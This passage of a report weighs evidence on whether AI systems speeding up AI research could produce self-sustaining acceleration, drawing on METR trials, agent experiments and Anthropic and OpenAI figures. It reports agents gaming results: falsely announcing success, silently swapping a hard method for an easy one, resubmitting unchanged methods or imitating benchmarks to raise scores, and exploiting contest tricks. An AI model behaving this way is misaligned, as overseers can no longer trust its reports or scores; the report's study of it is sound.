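The feedback loop is strong enough only if r is above a threshold of just under 1.8. Ho's estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year implies an r of 2.1 if effort triples each year, which is above the threshold. But a newer efficiency figure should be paired with a newer effort figure. If effort had been growing fivefold a year, r would be 1.43 and the loop would again be too weak.

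It may have grown faster recently, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues keep the threefold figure because their estimate of efficiency predates this change and because AI probably still accounts for a small share of research spending, though they have no data on that share. Their growth rates for the other inputs are also approximate, since they use total staff as a proxy for researchers and the world's AI chips as a proxy for experimental compute.

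### Why fourfold is probably too high

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold uplift is very likely an overestimate. Staff estimated it themselves, and it covers their work, which is only one input to research. If engineers work four times as fast but have no more compute for experiments, total research effort rises by less than fourfold.

The size of this correction depends on labour's share of the research budget. Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in 2024 that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labour has a weight of one third, a fourfold increase in labour multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 2.9% per ECI point. The loop would then have to be more than five times as strong to sustain itself. If compute and labour are complements, the shortfall would be larger.

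The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam reached a similar conclusion by his own calculation. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. He warned that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he may be doing the same.

Some errors could have the opposite effect. If the early tools slowed engineers down, as one METR experiment found for experienced programmers, the rise over the period was more than fourfold. The survey also accompanied Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one at the end of the 16-point comparison, so the uplift and the capability gain may not match.

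The other way to estimate b is to multiply γ (the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them) by AI's share of research spending, which avoids relying on self-reports. An older Epoch AI study of the trade-off between training and running models implies a γ of about 0.15 to 0.3 on the ECI scale. If r is 1, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15% threshold. At the lower value of γ, even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

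This supports the view that the loop is still too weak, because companies also spend heavily on staff and experiments, but it doesn't independently confirm the 9%. The estimate of γ combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models, and newer AI systems may gain much more from added intelligence than older ones did.

### A response that may be rising

The 9% is an average over more than a year, and the rate for the latest models could be much higher. If uplift rose from nothing to 1.5-fold over the first 8 ECI points and from 1.5-fold to fourfold over the next 8, the average would still be about 9% per point, but the rate would be 5% in the first half and 12% in the second. At 12%, an r of about 1.3 would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

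Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably rising. They argue that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. GPT-2 could barely write a coherent page, so making it somewhat better did nothing for research, whereas a small improvement to a model that already writes most of the code can let it take over more tasks. This argument is persuasive about the past, but it doesn't show that the response will keep rising. Once AI does most of what it can do in a laboratory, further gains in capability might raise research productivity less.

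The return to research could also fall while the response rises. In a post in autumn 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas argued that an intelligence explosion is less likely than many people in the industry believe. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that they accept that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of AI self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

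The rising effort needed per ECI point is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Suppose r is 1, efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and training compute stays fixed. Efficiency then adds about 7 ECI points a year, but each point takes three times as much effort as it did a year earlier. The effort per point would rise even if r were 2, because each point would still take a fixed percentage more effort than the last. An explosion depends on whether better AI supplies the extra effort.

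Their second conclusion has the same limitation if "harder to find" means that φ is below 1, as it was in the chip industry. But it is evidence against the view that AI research will escape diminishing returns altogether.

### Human records and AI researchers

All these estimates measure how progress responded when companies and universities employed more people and ran more experiments. More data of the same kind would not show how progress would respond to AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues' calculation works only if the two responses are alike.

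Past data on human research also provide little evidence about the effect of a sudden change in effort. For example, two different cases both give an r of 1. In the first, λ is 1 and φ is 0, so researchers never duplicate each other's work. In the second, λ is 0.2 and φ is 0.8, so adding people at any one time helps much less, but past discoveries help more. If effort and efficiency have both tripled every year for a long time, both cases fit the data equally well.

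If AI multiplied research effort by 100 within a few weeks, progress would immediately become 100 times as fast in the first case and only 2.5 times as fast in the second. Erdil and colleagues cite Tiago Sequeira and Pedro Neves's survey of many earlier studies, which found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. That makes a 100-fold speedup unlikely when the researchers are people. For AI, the diminishing returns could be stronger, because a thousand copies of one model might all try the same idea, or weaker, because the copies might share their results so quickly that they waste less effort than a thousand people would.

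## Experiments on AI systems doing AI research

Experiments can show how well AI does research, which records of human research can't. Researchers have tested AI as an assistant to programmers and as an agent, a system that plans and carries out a task on its own using tools such as a code editor. So far, agents have done well on tasks that a computer can score but poorly on open questions, where part of the work is deciding what would count as an answer.

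### Programmers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in large open-source projects they regularly worked on. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

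The programmers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it. Even after finishing, they believed that AI had cut the time by 20%. This is a good reason to distrust self-reported productivity gains, including the fourfold gain reported by Anthropic's staff.

Earlier field studies measured output by lines of code or submitted changes, and found that AI raised it by 14% to 51%. But AI can raise those counts without helping programmers get more done, because it may write longer code or lead them to split their work into smaller pieces. In METR's trial, the programmers defined each task before they knew whether they could use AI, so neither effect could inflate the result.

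Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, because the programmers had worked on their projects for five years on average and the projects had strict quality standards. The tools they used are also long out of date.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). The last column of the table expresses the change in time as a speed relative to working without AI.

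| Group | AI tools | Change in time per task | Confidence interval | Speed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 16 programmers | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| 10 of the original programmers | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| 47 new programmers | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both later intervals are consistent with AI making no difference. METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the study. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand.

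Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI, and AI cuts five of them to one hour each but doesn't help with the others. AI then reduces the total from 100 hours to 55. If the programmer withholds the five tasks that AI speeds up from a study, the study will find no effect.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models probably speed up programmers materially. The direction of the change is plausible, but the data are weak evidence of its size. The size has also become harder to measure, because programmers now run several agents at once and the time spent on any one task is no longer well defined. METR plans to try shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which it chooses the tasks.

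### What $10,000 of AI research buys

Studies of agents that work alone avoid some of these problems, since researchers can compare what an agent and a person achieve with the same budget. METR (July 2026) proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which the two make equal progress. The agent achieves more below that budget, and the person achieves more above it.

METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. The contest resembles the early training of large models on a far smaller scale, and at least one method invented for it has been used in much larger models.

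To estimate the cost of progress made by people, METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the hours of work behind each record. The estimates came to roughly 16 hours for each 1% improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

This effort did not seem to rise as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. In Jones's equation, that would put φ close to 1, so progress could accelerate even if better AI boosted research only weakly. But METR doubts that the effort would stay constant over a wider range. The estimates are also rough, because they leave out the outside research that contestants relied on, and the AI model's guesses of contestants' hours matched the hours they reported only weakly.

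METR then ran six AI models as agents, starting from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each agent could use 32 chips and spend up to about $10,000 over five days. The apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, disappeared when METR retested them. The other four had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $2,300.

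By the end, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. At METR's estimated rate, people would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The contest's maintainer judged only about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and 50% of GPT-5.5's worth adopting. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the model reached the target. He described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", although he liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how training data reaches the chips.

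METR's *Notes* summarize a March 2026 check of patches that recent AI agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the automatic tests.

The dollar figures depend heavily on how much human progress costs. If people need $1,000 for a 1% gain, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if they need $10,000, it rises to $14,400. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, because experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But it doubts a cheaper setup would have produced a much larger final gain.

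Comparing the models with each other is more informative, because the newer ones made real improvements where the older ones made none. This is direct evidence that better AI gets more research done on this kind of problem. But METR estimates that people's work on the contest was worth $250,000, and even the longest horizon is only about 1% of that. The experiment also didn't measure what people and AI could achieve together.

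### Why the gains run out

Running an agent twice does not double its gain. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples quickly but can't reach the top of the tree. People pick more slowly but can reach every apple. Let h be the share of apples within the robot's reach, A the money spent on the robot and P the money spent on people. With a and p for the rates at which the robot and people find apples, the share left on the tree is:

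h × e^(−aA − pP) + (1 − h) × e^(−pP)

Both robot and people pick the low apples, so both appear in the first term. Only people appear in the second. Suppose the robot can reach 20% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as people do. If all the money goes to one or the other, with a at 1 and p at 0.1 per $1,000, the harvests are:

| Spending | Picked by the robot alone | Picked by people alone |
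|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 12.6% | 9.5% |
| $2,000 | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| $5,000 | 19.9% | 39.3% |
| $10,000 | 20.0% | 63.2% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is about $1,840. But an efficient manager would stop using the robot after spending about $810 on it, when another dollar spent on people would get just as many apples picked. By then the robot has picked 11% of the apples. Paying people to pick them would have cost about $1,180, so the robot has saved about $370. This saving is the same whether the whole project costs $5,000 or $500,000.

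In this model, an agent gives research a one-time jump but doesn't change the growth rate afterwards. People still pick the same percentage of the remaining apples per dollar. A better agent with a longer reach brings another jump, and then the gains run out again. Most economic models of the loop can't produce this pattern because they describe the state of technology with a single number and so don't distinguish easy improvements from hard ones.

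Actual agents seem to behave somewhat like the robot. Cunningham (2026) observes in *Expenditure on Agents* that they tend either to do a task more cheaply than people or to fail at it. As of April 2026, METR (2026) counted four recent speedrun records credited to AI agents. Cunningham and Shetty describe two that each made training about 1% faster, one by using a faster library function and the other by combining two operations on the chip. By contrast, Muon, a new way of adjusting a model's parameters that people invented during the contest, cut training time by 21%.

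They also cite an experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent tried about 700 changes to a small training program in two days. About 20 of the changes combined cut the time to train a GPT-2-level model by about 11%. Karpathy said the improvements were real but not yet novel research.

An important weakness of the model is that it defines a low apple as whatever an agent can pick, so it doesn't predict which improvements the next AI model will be able to find. It also leaves out the help that agents give people and the possibility that each human discovery brings more apples within the agent's reach. In practice, frequent new AI models could turn the separate jumps into smooth growth. Cunningham and Shetty are unsure how far agents can reach, and estimate that agents' contribution on such problems is worth between one week and about a month of professional work.

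### From 3 times to 52 times

The largest gains have come on a task in which Anthropic has its models speed up code for training an AI model. In the post *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026, a 17-fold rise in 11 months.

This is strong evidence that newer models are better at optimizing code, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic trains its models 52 times as fast. A 52-fold speed-up is possible only if the original code ran at less than 2% of the speed it could reach. Code that engineers have already tuned for years, like the chip code that Cunningham and colleagues describe, can't be sped up nearly as much.

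The apple-picking model explains why agents did so much better on Anthropic's task than in METR's experiment. An agent that starts with untouched code can still make all the easy improvements. In the speedrun, people and some earlier agents had already made most of them.

Knowledge of past solutions can also inflate scores. In earlier runs, METR started its agents from a speedrun record set in November 2024, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply known improvements from later records. METR excluded those runs from its results and restarted from the March 2026 record, after checking that the models showed no knowledge of later records.

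A rising score on one such task could also reflect a narrow capability that does not extend to the rest of AI research. Even if the capability does extend, the rise from 3 to 52 does not give a growth rate for AI progress, because a laboratory can remove the same waste from its code only once.

### Research questions without a score

Much AI research has no score to improve. Researchers have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it and notice when an approach has failed.

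*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes an attempt to automate research from finding an idea to writing the paper. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed ideas and planned experiments, and Anthropic's Claude models wrote code and papers. Trehan and Chopra selected four ideas after consulting the researchers whose papers had inspired those ideas, and three of the projects failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required an AI as first author and accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions.

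The agents often replaced a difficult plan with an easy one. In one project, a training run hit its time limit with only 1% of the steps complete, and the agent switched from the new method it was supposed to test to a standard one. Agents also announced success when the results were clearly bad. In another case, an agent kept testing an idea even though its baseline, the ordinary method used for comparison, performed 95% below published results.

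Four projects are too few to estimate a success rate, and the models were out of date by mid-2026. People stopped most of the failed experiments and helped edit the final paper, so even the successful project was not fully autonomous.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a more demanding test with Claude Opus 4.8, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far people can control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

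The agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for running AI models and more for chips. The papers' authors then graded its work as they would a conference submission. They knew the problems well enough to judge real progress, and the agent couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public.

The agents did all the engineering, with human help for only one software bug. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to run into errors they couldn't resolve.

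But the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had begun with hypotheses similar to the authors' own, then abandoned the most ambitious ones within ten hours after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. Both finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent.

The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. Those reviews identified many of the flaws that Kirgis and colleagues later criticised, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could supply the reward for training better researchers, which would make open-ended research more like a task with a score. This would be important, but two bad papers aren't enough to show whether the reviewers recognise good work or reject everything.

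Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and found nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that one model or one badly designed tool caused the failures. They plan to test newer models, which may have better judgement.

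The result matters for an intelligence explosion only to the extent that AI progress depends on this kind of research, and Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much it does. If most progress comes from improving well-defined scores, agents could speed it up a great deal without writing a good conference paper. But if progress depends on occasional changes as large as the switch to transformers, agents' weak judgement could keep limiting it long after they have taken over the engineering.

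### Alignment research with a score

Agents can do better when people turn an open problem into a set of measurements. Chen, Wen and Kirchner did this for alignment, the problem of getting AI to behave as people intend, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery and revealing private information, and selected several benchmarks for each.

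Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted its code to another AI for approval. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result with the other agents. The rules forbade copying the behaviour of stronger models or training on the benchmarks themselves.

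For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies them instead of adding them, so that an agent could not succeed on one benchmark while ignoring the others. A method that closed 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on the third scored zero, whereas an ordinary average would have given it 40%.

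The best methods improved all ten behaviours, including on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. These results are better evidence of real improvement than a rising score on the original tests alone.

The comparison with people is weaker. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the ten problems, and Chen and colleagues then tested the ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average to surpass it. But the researchers couldn't see their results and try again, whereas each winning AI method was the best of about 150 attempts. On three of the seven problems, no human idea helped while also passing the check that the model's general ability hadn't declined.

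This comparison shows that agents can test many ideas cheaply, since running the AI cost about $4 an hour and each researcher was paid $150 an hour. It can't show that agents are better researchers, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. Starting an agent from a human idea didn't improve its results, which suggests that the agents needed little guidance once people had provided the benchmarks.

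Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 recorded attempts because agents had cheated, for example by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, or by building training data that imitated the benchmark. A self-improvement loop that rewarded such cheating would raise its score without producing better AI.

### One turn of the loop

In a few cases, AI systems have helped build or train AI. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) uses Gemini models to propose changes to programs. It tests each version automatically and builds on the ones that score best. According to Cunningham and Shetty, AlphaEvolve made an important piece of the code for training Gemini 23% faster and found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.

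This is one turn of the loop, since Gemini helped make later Gemini models faster to train. But that piece of code is only a small part of a training run. In the paper that introduced AlphaEvolve, Alexander Novikov and colleagues report that the change cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, it improves by that much in a little over three days.

Just to double the pace of progress, AI would have to find another saving of this size about every three days, on top of the progress already under way. For the acceleration to sustain itself, the savings would have to become more frequent or larger as the models improved.

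Cunningham and Shetty extend their apple model to show when this would happen. The robot now grows taller by eating the apples it picks, which brings more apples within reach. Suppose the first harvest raises its reach by 5 centimetres. If the apples in that new 5-centimetre strip raise it by another 6, those in the next strip by 7.2, and so on, the robot's growth accelerates without human help. If the later gains are instead 4 centimetres, then 3.2, and so on, its reach never rises by more than 25 centimetres. Someone who sees only the first 5-centimetre gain can't tell which case will follow, because that depends on how many apples grow higher up.

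More recent examples of AI helping to build AI involve larger parts of training. Kirgis and colleagues report that OpenAI claimed in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved the company's researchers several weeks. They also note that OpenAI's 81-page document describing these models doesn't mention this contribution. Even if the claim is correct, saving several weeks of work on a smaller model doesn't show that the next leading model will be better at research.

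Chen and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 as an automated researcher to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. With only about 2,400 training examples, the trained model came close to the released model's scores on the ten behaviours they studied. Other companies' released models needed hundreds or thousands of times as much data for this stage, though their developers were training for much more than ten behaviours. So one AI did useful work on the training of another, but a feedback loop requires that this work also make the new model better at AI research. A model that deceives people less often isn't necessarily better at designing the next one.

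## What AI companies report about their own research

Companies that build AI have the best view of how much AI contributes to their research, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published detailed figures on this. Most of these figures count activity, such as lines of code, hours of agent use or tasks delegated to AI, but the strength of the feedback loop depends on how much faster a company finds improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of the improvement in models comes from AI-generated ideas.

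### The share of code that AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the company's merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared codebase, was more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic counts the lines that its records attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because the records have gaps and people didn't write all of the remaining lines by hand.

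Anthropic's leaders have also said that AI writes 90% or more of the company's code, a figure that includes scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier, similar claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It estimated that AI wrote about 50% of merged lines at the time, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code, including single-use scripts. The share written by AI therefore depends heavily on which code is counted.

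People also have to check the code that AI writes, which reduces the time it saves. Suppose a research project takes a team 100 hours, and then AI starts writing 80% of the code. The team still writes the other 20% and spends longer on review:

| Stage | Hours without AI | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing and designing experiments | 20 | 20 |
| Writing code | 25 | 5 |
| Reviewing and fixing code | 10 | 15 |
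| Waiting for experiments to run | 30 | 30 |
| Analysing results | 15 | 15 |
| Total | 100 | 85 |

The team now works about 18% faster. If λ, the elasticity of new improvements with respect to research effort, is 0.5, algorithmic efficiency improves only about 8% faster. Even this assumes the company has enough spare chips for the additional experiments.

Anthropic has already run into one of these limits. As its staff produced more code, human review became a bottleneck. Claude now also checks every proposed change, and Anthropic calculates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. If AI also did all the reviewing in the example, the project would take 70 hours and the team would work 1.43 times as fast.

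### Eight times as much code

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this increase is almost certainly larger than the true gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

A different count gives a much smaller increase. Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics* reports that engineers merged 67% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for approval) per day as they adopted Claude Code, the company's coding agent. They wrote 70–90% of their code with its help. The two counts may cover different periods, and pull requests may have become longer, so the true gain could lie between the two figures or outside that range.

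In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa argues that the eightfold increase still implies a large uplift. He concludes that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

A simple model shows how eight times as much code could double productivity. Let C be the amount of code a researcher produces, W the amount of other work, and s the share of working time that goes into code:

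output = C^s × W^(1−s)

In this model, researchers keep spending the same share of their time on code when it becomes faster to write, so they produce more of it. W stays the same, so an eightfold increase in C multiplies output by 8^s. Output doubles if code takes a third of their time, rises 1.52-fold if it takes a fifth, and rises 2.83-fold if it takes half.

The result is much larger than in the 100-hour example because researchers here find good uses for the extra code. They might build tools that save them time elsewhere or test ideas they would otherwise have skipped. If half of the new code is padding, C effectively rises fourfold, and with s at a third, output rises only 1.59-fold. Kwa's conclusion is plausible, but it depends on the value of the extra code, which a count of lines doesn't measure. The conclusion is also about the productivity of individual researchers. If their labour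 has a weight of one third in total research effort, doubling their productivity raises the total by 26%.

### What employees estimate

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the model as without any AI. Cunningham and colleagues used this figure to test whether the loop was already self-sustaining.

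The question sensibly covered only the kinds of projects that people would have worked on anyway. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. But Anthropic says such work wouldn't have happened without AI, so counting it as four years of output would exaggerate its value.

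Anthropic expects that the true uplift was somewhat lower than fourfold. Respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR's trial had already shown that programmers can believe AI is speeding them up when it is slowing them down.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its headcount, agents would have to make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive (1/0.6) to offset the loss of 40% of the team.

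That is much less than fourfold, but the two answers aren't directly comparable. Researchers might be reluctant to give up colleagues even in a hypothetical question. They may also have assumed they would keep older agents, in which case the uplift over having no AI at all would be higher.

Surveys can also understate how useful AI is for research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of employees, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR reviewed this argument in May 2026 and concluded that the report did not adequately support it. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

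The size of the sample matters. If none of 15 respondents in a random sample thinks a model could do a certain job, up to 18% of all employees could still think it could, at the usual 95% confidence level.

METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the danger of AI greatly accelerating research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

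### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic also has an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. *2027*, a blog post by therandomarchivist about the pace of AI development, reports that Claude led fewer than 1% of the measured research tasks in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated with researchers on more than 90% of tasks. Humans still supervised the tasks Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks.

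This is closer to a measure of research than a count of lines is, but it measures the share of work rather than its speed. If the 26% represents working time, Claude needs no time for its part, and everything else takes as long as before, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. It would go faster if Claude also saved time on the tasks it doesn't lead.

The true effect could also be smaller. If people do the same 100 tasks as before and agents add 35 less important ones, Claude leads 26% of tasks (35 of 135), even though the original work goes no faster. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to show that Claude now leads tasks that people used to lead, and that these tasks matter as much as the rest.

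The speed of the rise still matters because, in models where human labour is the bottleneck, the strength of the loop depends on how quickly better AI reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is hard to explain if AI is only getting better at tasks it could already do. How far the share can rise above 26% depends on whether the remaining tasks are like those Claude has taken over or need abilities it lacks.

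### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted that the company would have AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026. The Information reported that he expected more advanced AI researchers by March 2028. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, announced that the company had reached the first goal, by its own measurements. OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

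The definition doesn't specify how often the system has to succeed. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and OpenAI later reported these success rates for agents working on their own:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents working alone still failed at most tasks that would take a person half a day to a full day. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the 4–8 hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

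Higher success rates can have an abrupt effect on productivity. Suppose a task takes a researcher six hours by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes one hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand after all. With a success rate of 13%, the average time is:

1 + 0.87 × 6 = 6.2 hours

At a success rate of 13%, the agent makes the researcher slightly slower. At 35%, the average time falls to 4.9 hours, which makes the researcher 1.22 times as fast as without the agent. Another 22-point rise, to 57%, helps more than the first and makes the researcher 1.68 times as fast.

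This supports Cunningham and colleagues' view that research effort now responds more strongly to better AI than it used to. But even a perfect agent would make the researcher only six times as fast, because instructing it and checking its work would still take an hour.

Agents' success also varies with the kind of work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved code for running finished models for users. People still have to do much of the work on a project that needs all three.

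### More agents and more computing power

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in its research organisation. This figure measures running time, so it doesn't mean agents did three times as much work as people. If a researcher runs three agents all day, two fail, and the third saves two hours, the agents have run for three workdays but raised productivity by only a third.

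Spending on agents has risen even faster than their success rates. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used just over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the daily figure rose from just over $7,000 to $23,000. This spending matters for the feedback loop because the more of its research budget a company spends on AI agents, the more it gains from improving them. But OpenAI's cost of running a model differs from the list price, so these figures don't measure AI's share of the budget.

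OpenAI's July 2026 report of a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute running internal coding models doesn't reveal it either. A share can't exceed 100%, so it must have started at 1% or less. It might have risen from 0.1% to 10%, for example. Using the higher estimate of γ from Cunningham and colleagues, 0.3, and treating the share of compute as a share of the budget, the response of research effort to AI capability (b) would then be:

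b = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

That is a fifth of the 0.15 needed for self-sustaining acceleration when the return to research is 1. If the share had instead risen from 0.5% to 50%, b would be 0.15 and the loop would be at the threshold. The same 100-fold rise could therefore reflect either a very weak loop or a nearly self-sustaining one.

OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that this coincided with both greater use of its coding agents and a large increase in computing power, so it isn't clear how much of the rise was due to AI.

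In August, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the computing power those models used in one kind of training fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments they wanted to run, which suggests that a shortage of chips was already limiting their work. If so, more agents would speed up research by less than the growth in their use implies, unless the agents also made better use of the chips.

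### Choosing what to work on

At both OpenAI and Anthropic, people still decide which questions to pursue. High-level planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, and Anthropic considers choosing problems to be people's main remaining advantage.

Anthropic tested whether its models are catching up with researchers at choosing what to do next. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, gave various Claude models the session up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, given the session's outcome, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, gave the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

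The researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, a model with rates of 64% and 20% would win 42% of the time overall. The test therefore shows that newer models have better judgement than older ones, but not that they have better judgement than researchers.

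In another project, Anthropic had Claude agents study whether a weak AI model can train a stronger one. A score of 0% meant the strong model did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours. Their work cost about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring system, and the agents' methods didn't work as well on the larger models that Anthropic uses in its products.

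Favaro and Clark argue in Anthropic's report that AI progress would accelerate even if Claude never learned to choose good problems. They think most progress comes from trying something at a larger scale, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Claude is good at this work, so people could spend most of their time on the small part that sets the direction. They call the result "compounding acceleration".

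Favaro and Clark's argument supports a large speed-up better than a compounding one. If setting the direction is 5% of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research goes 20 times as fast, provided there are enough chips. After that, a better model can speed up research further only by taking over some of the remaining 5%, which they assume it can't do. They may also underestimate the importance of rare new ideas such as the transformer, which accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

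### Google's statements and OpenAI's "High" rating

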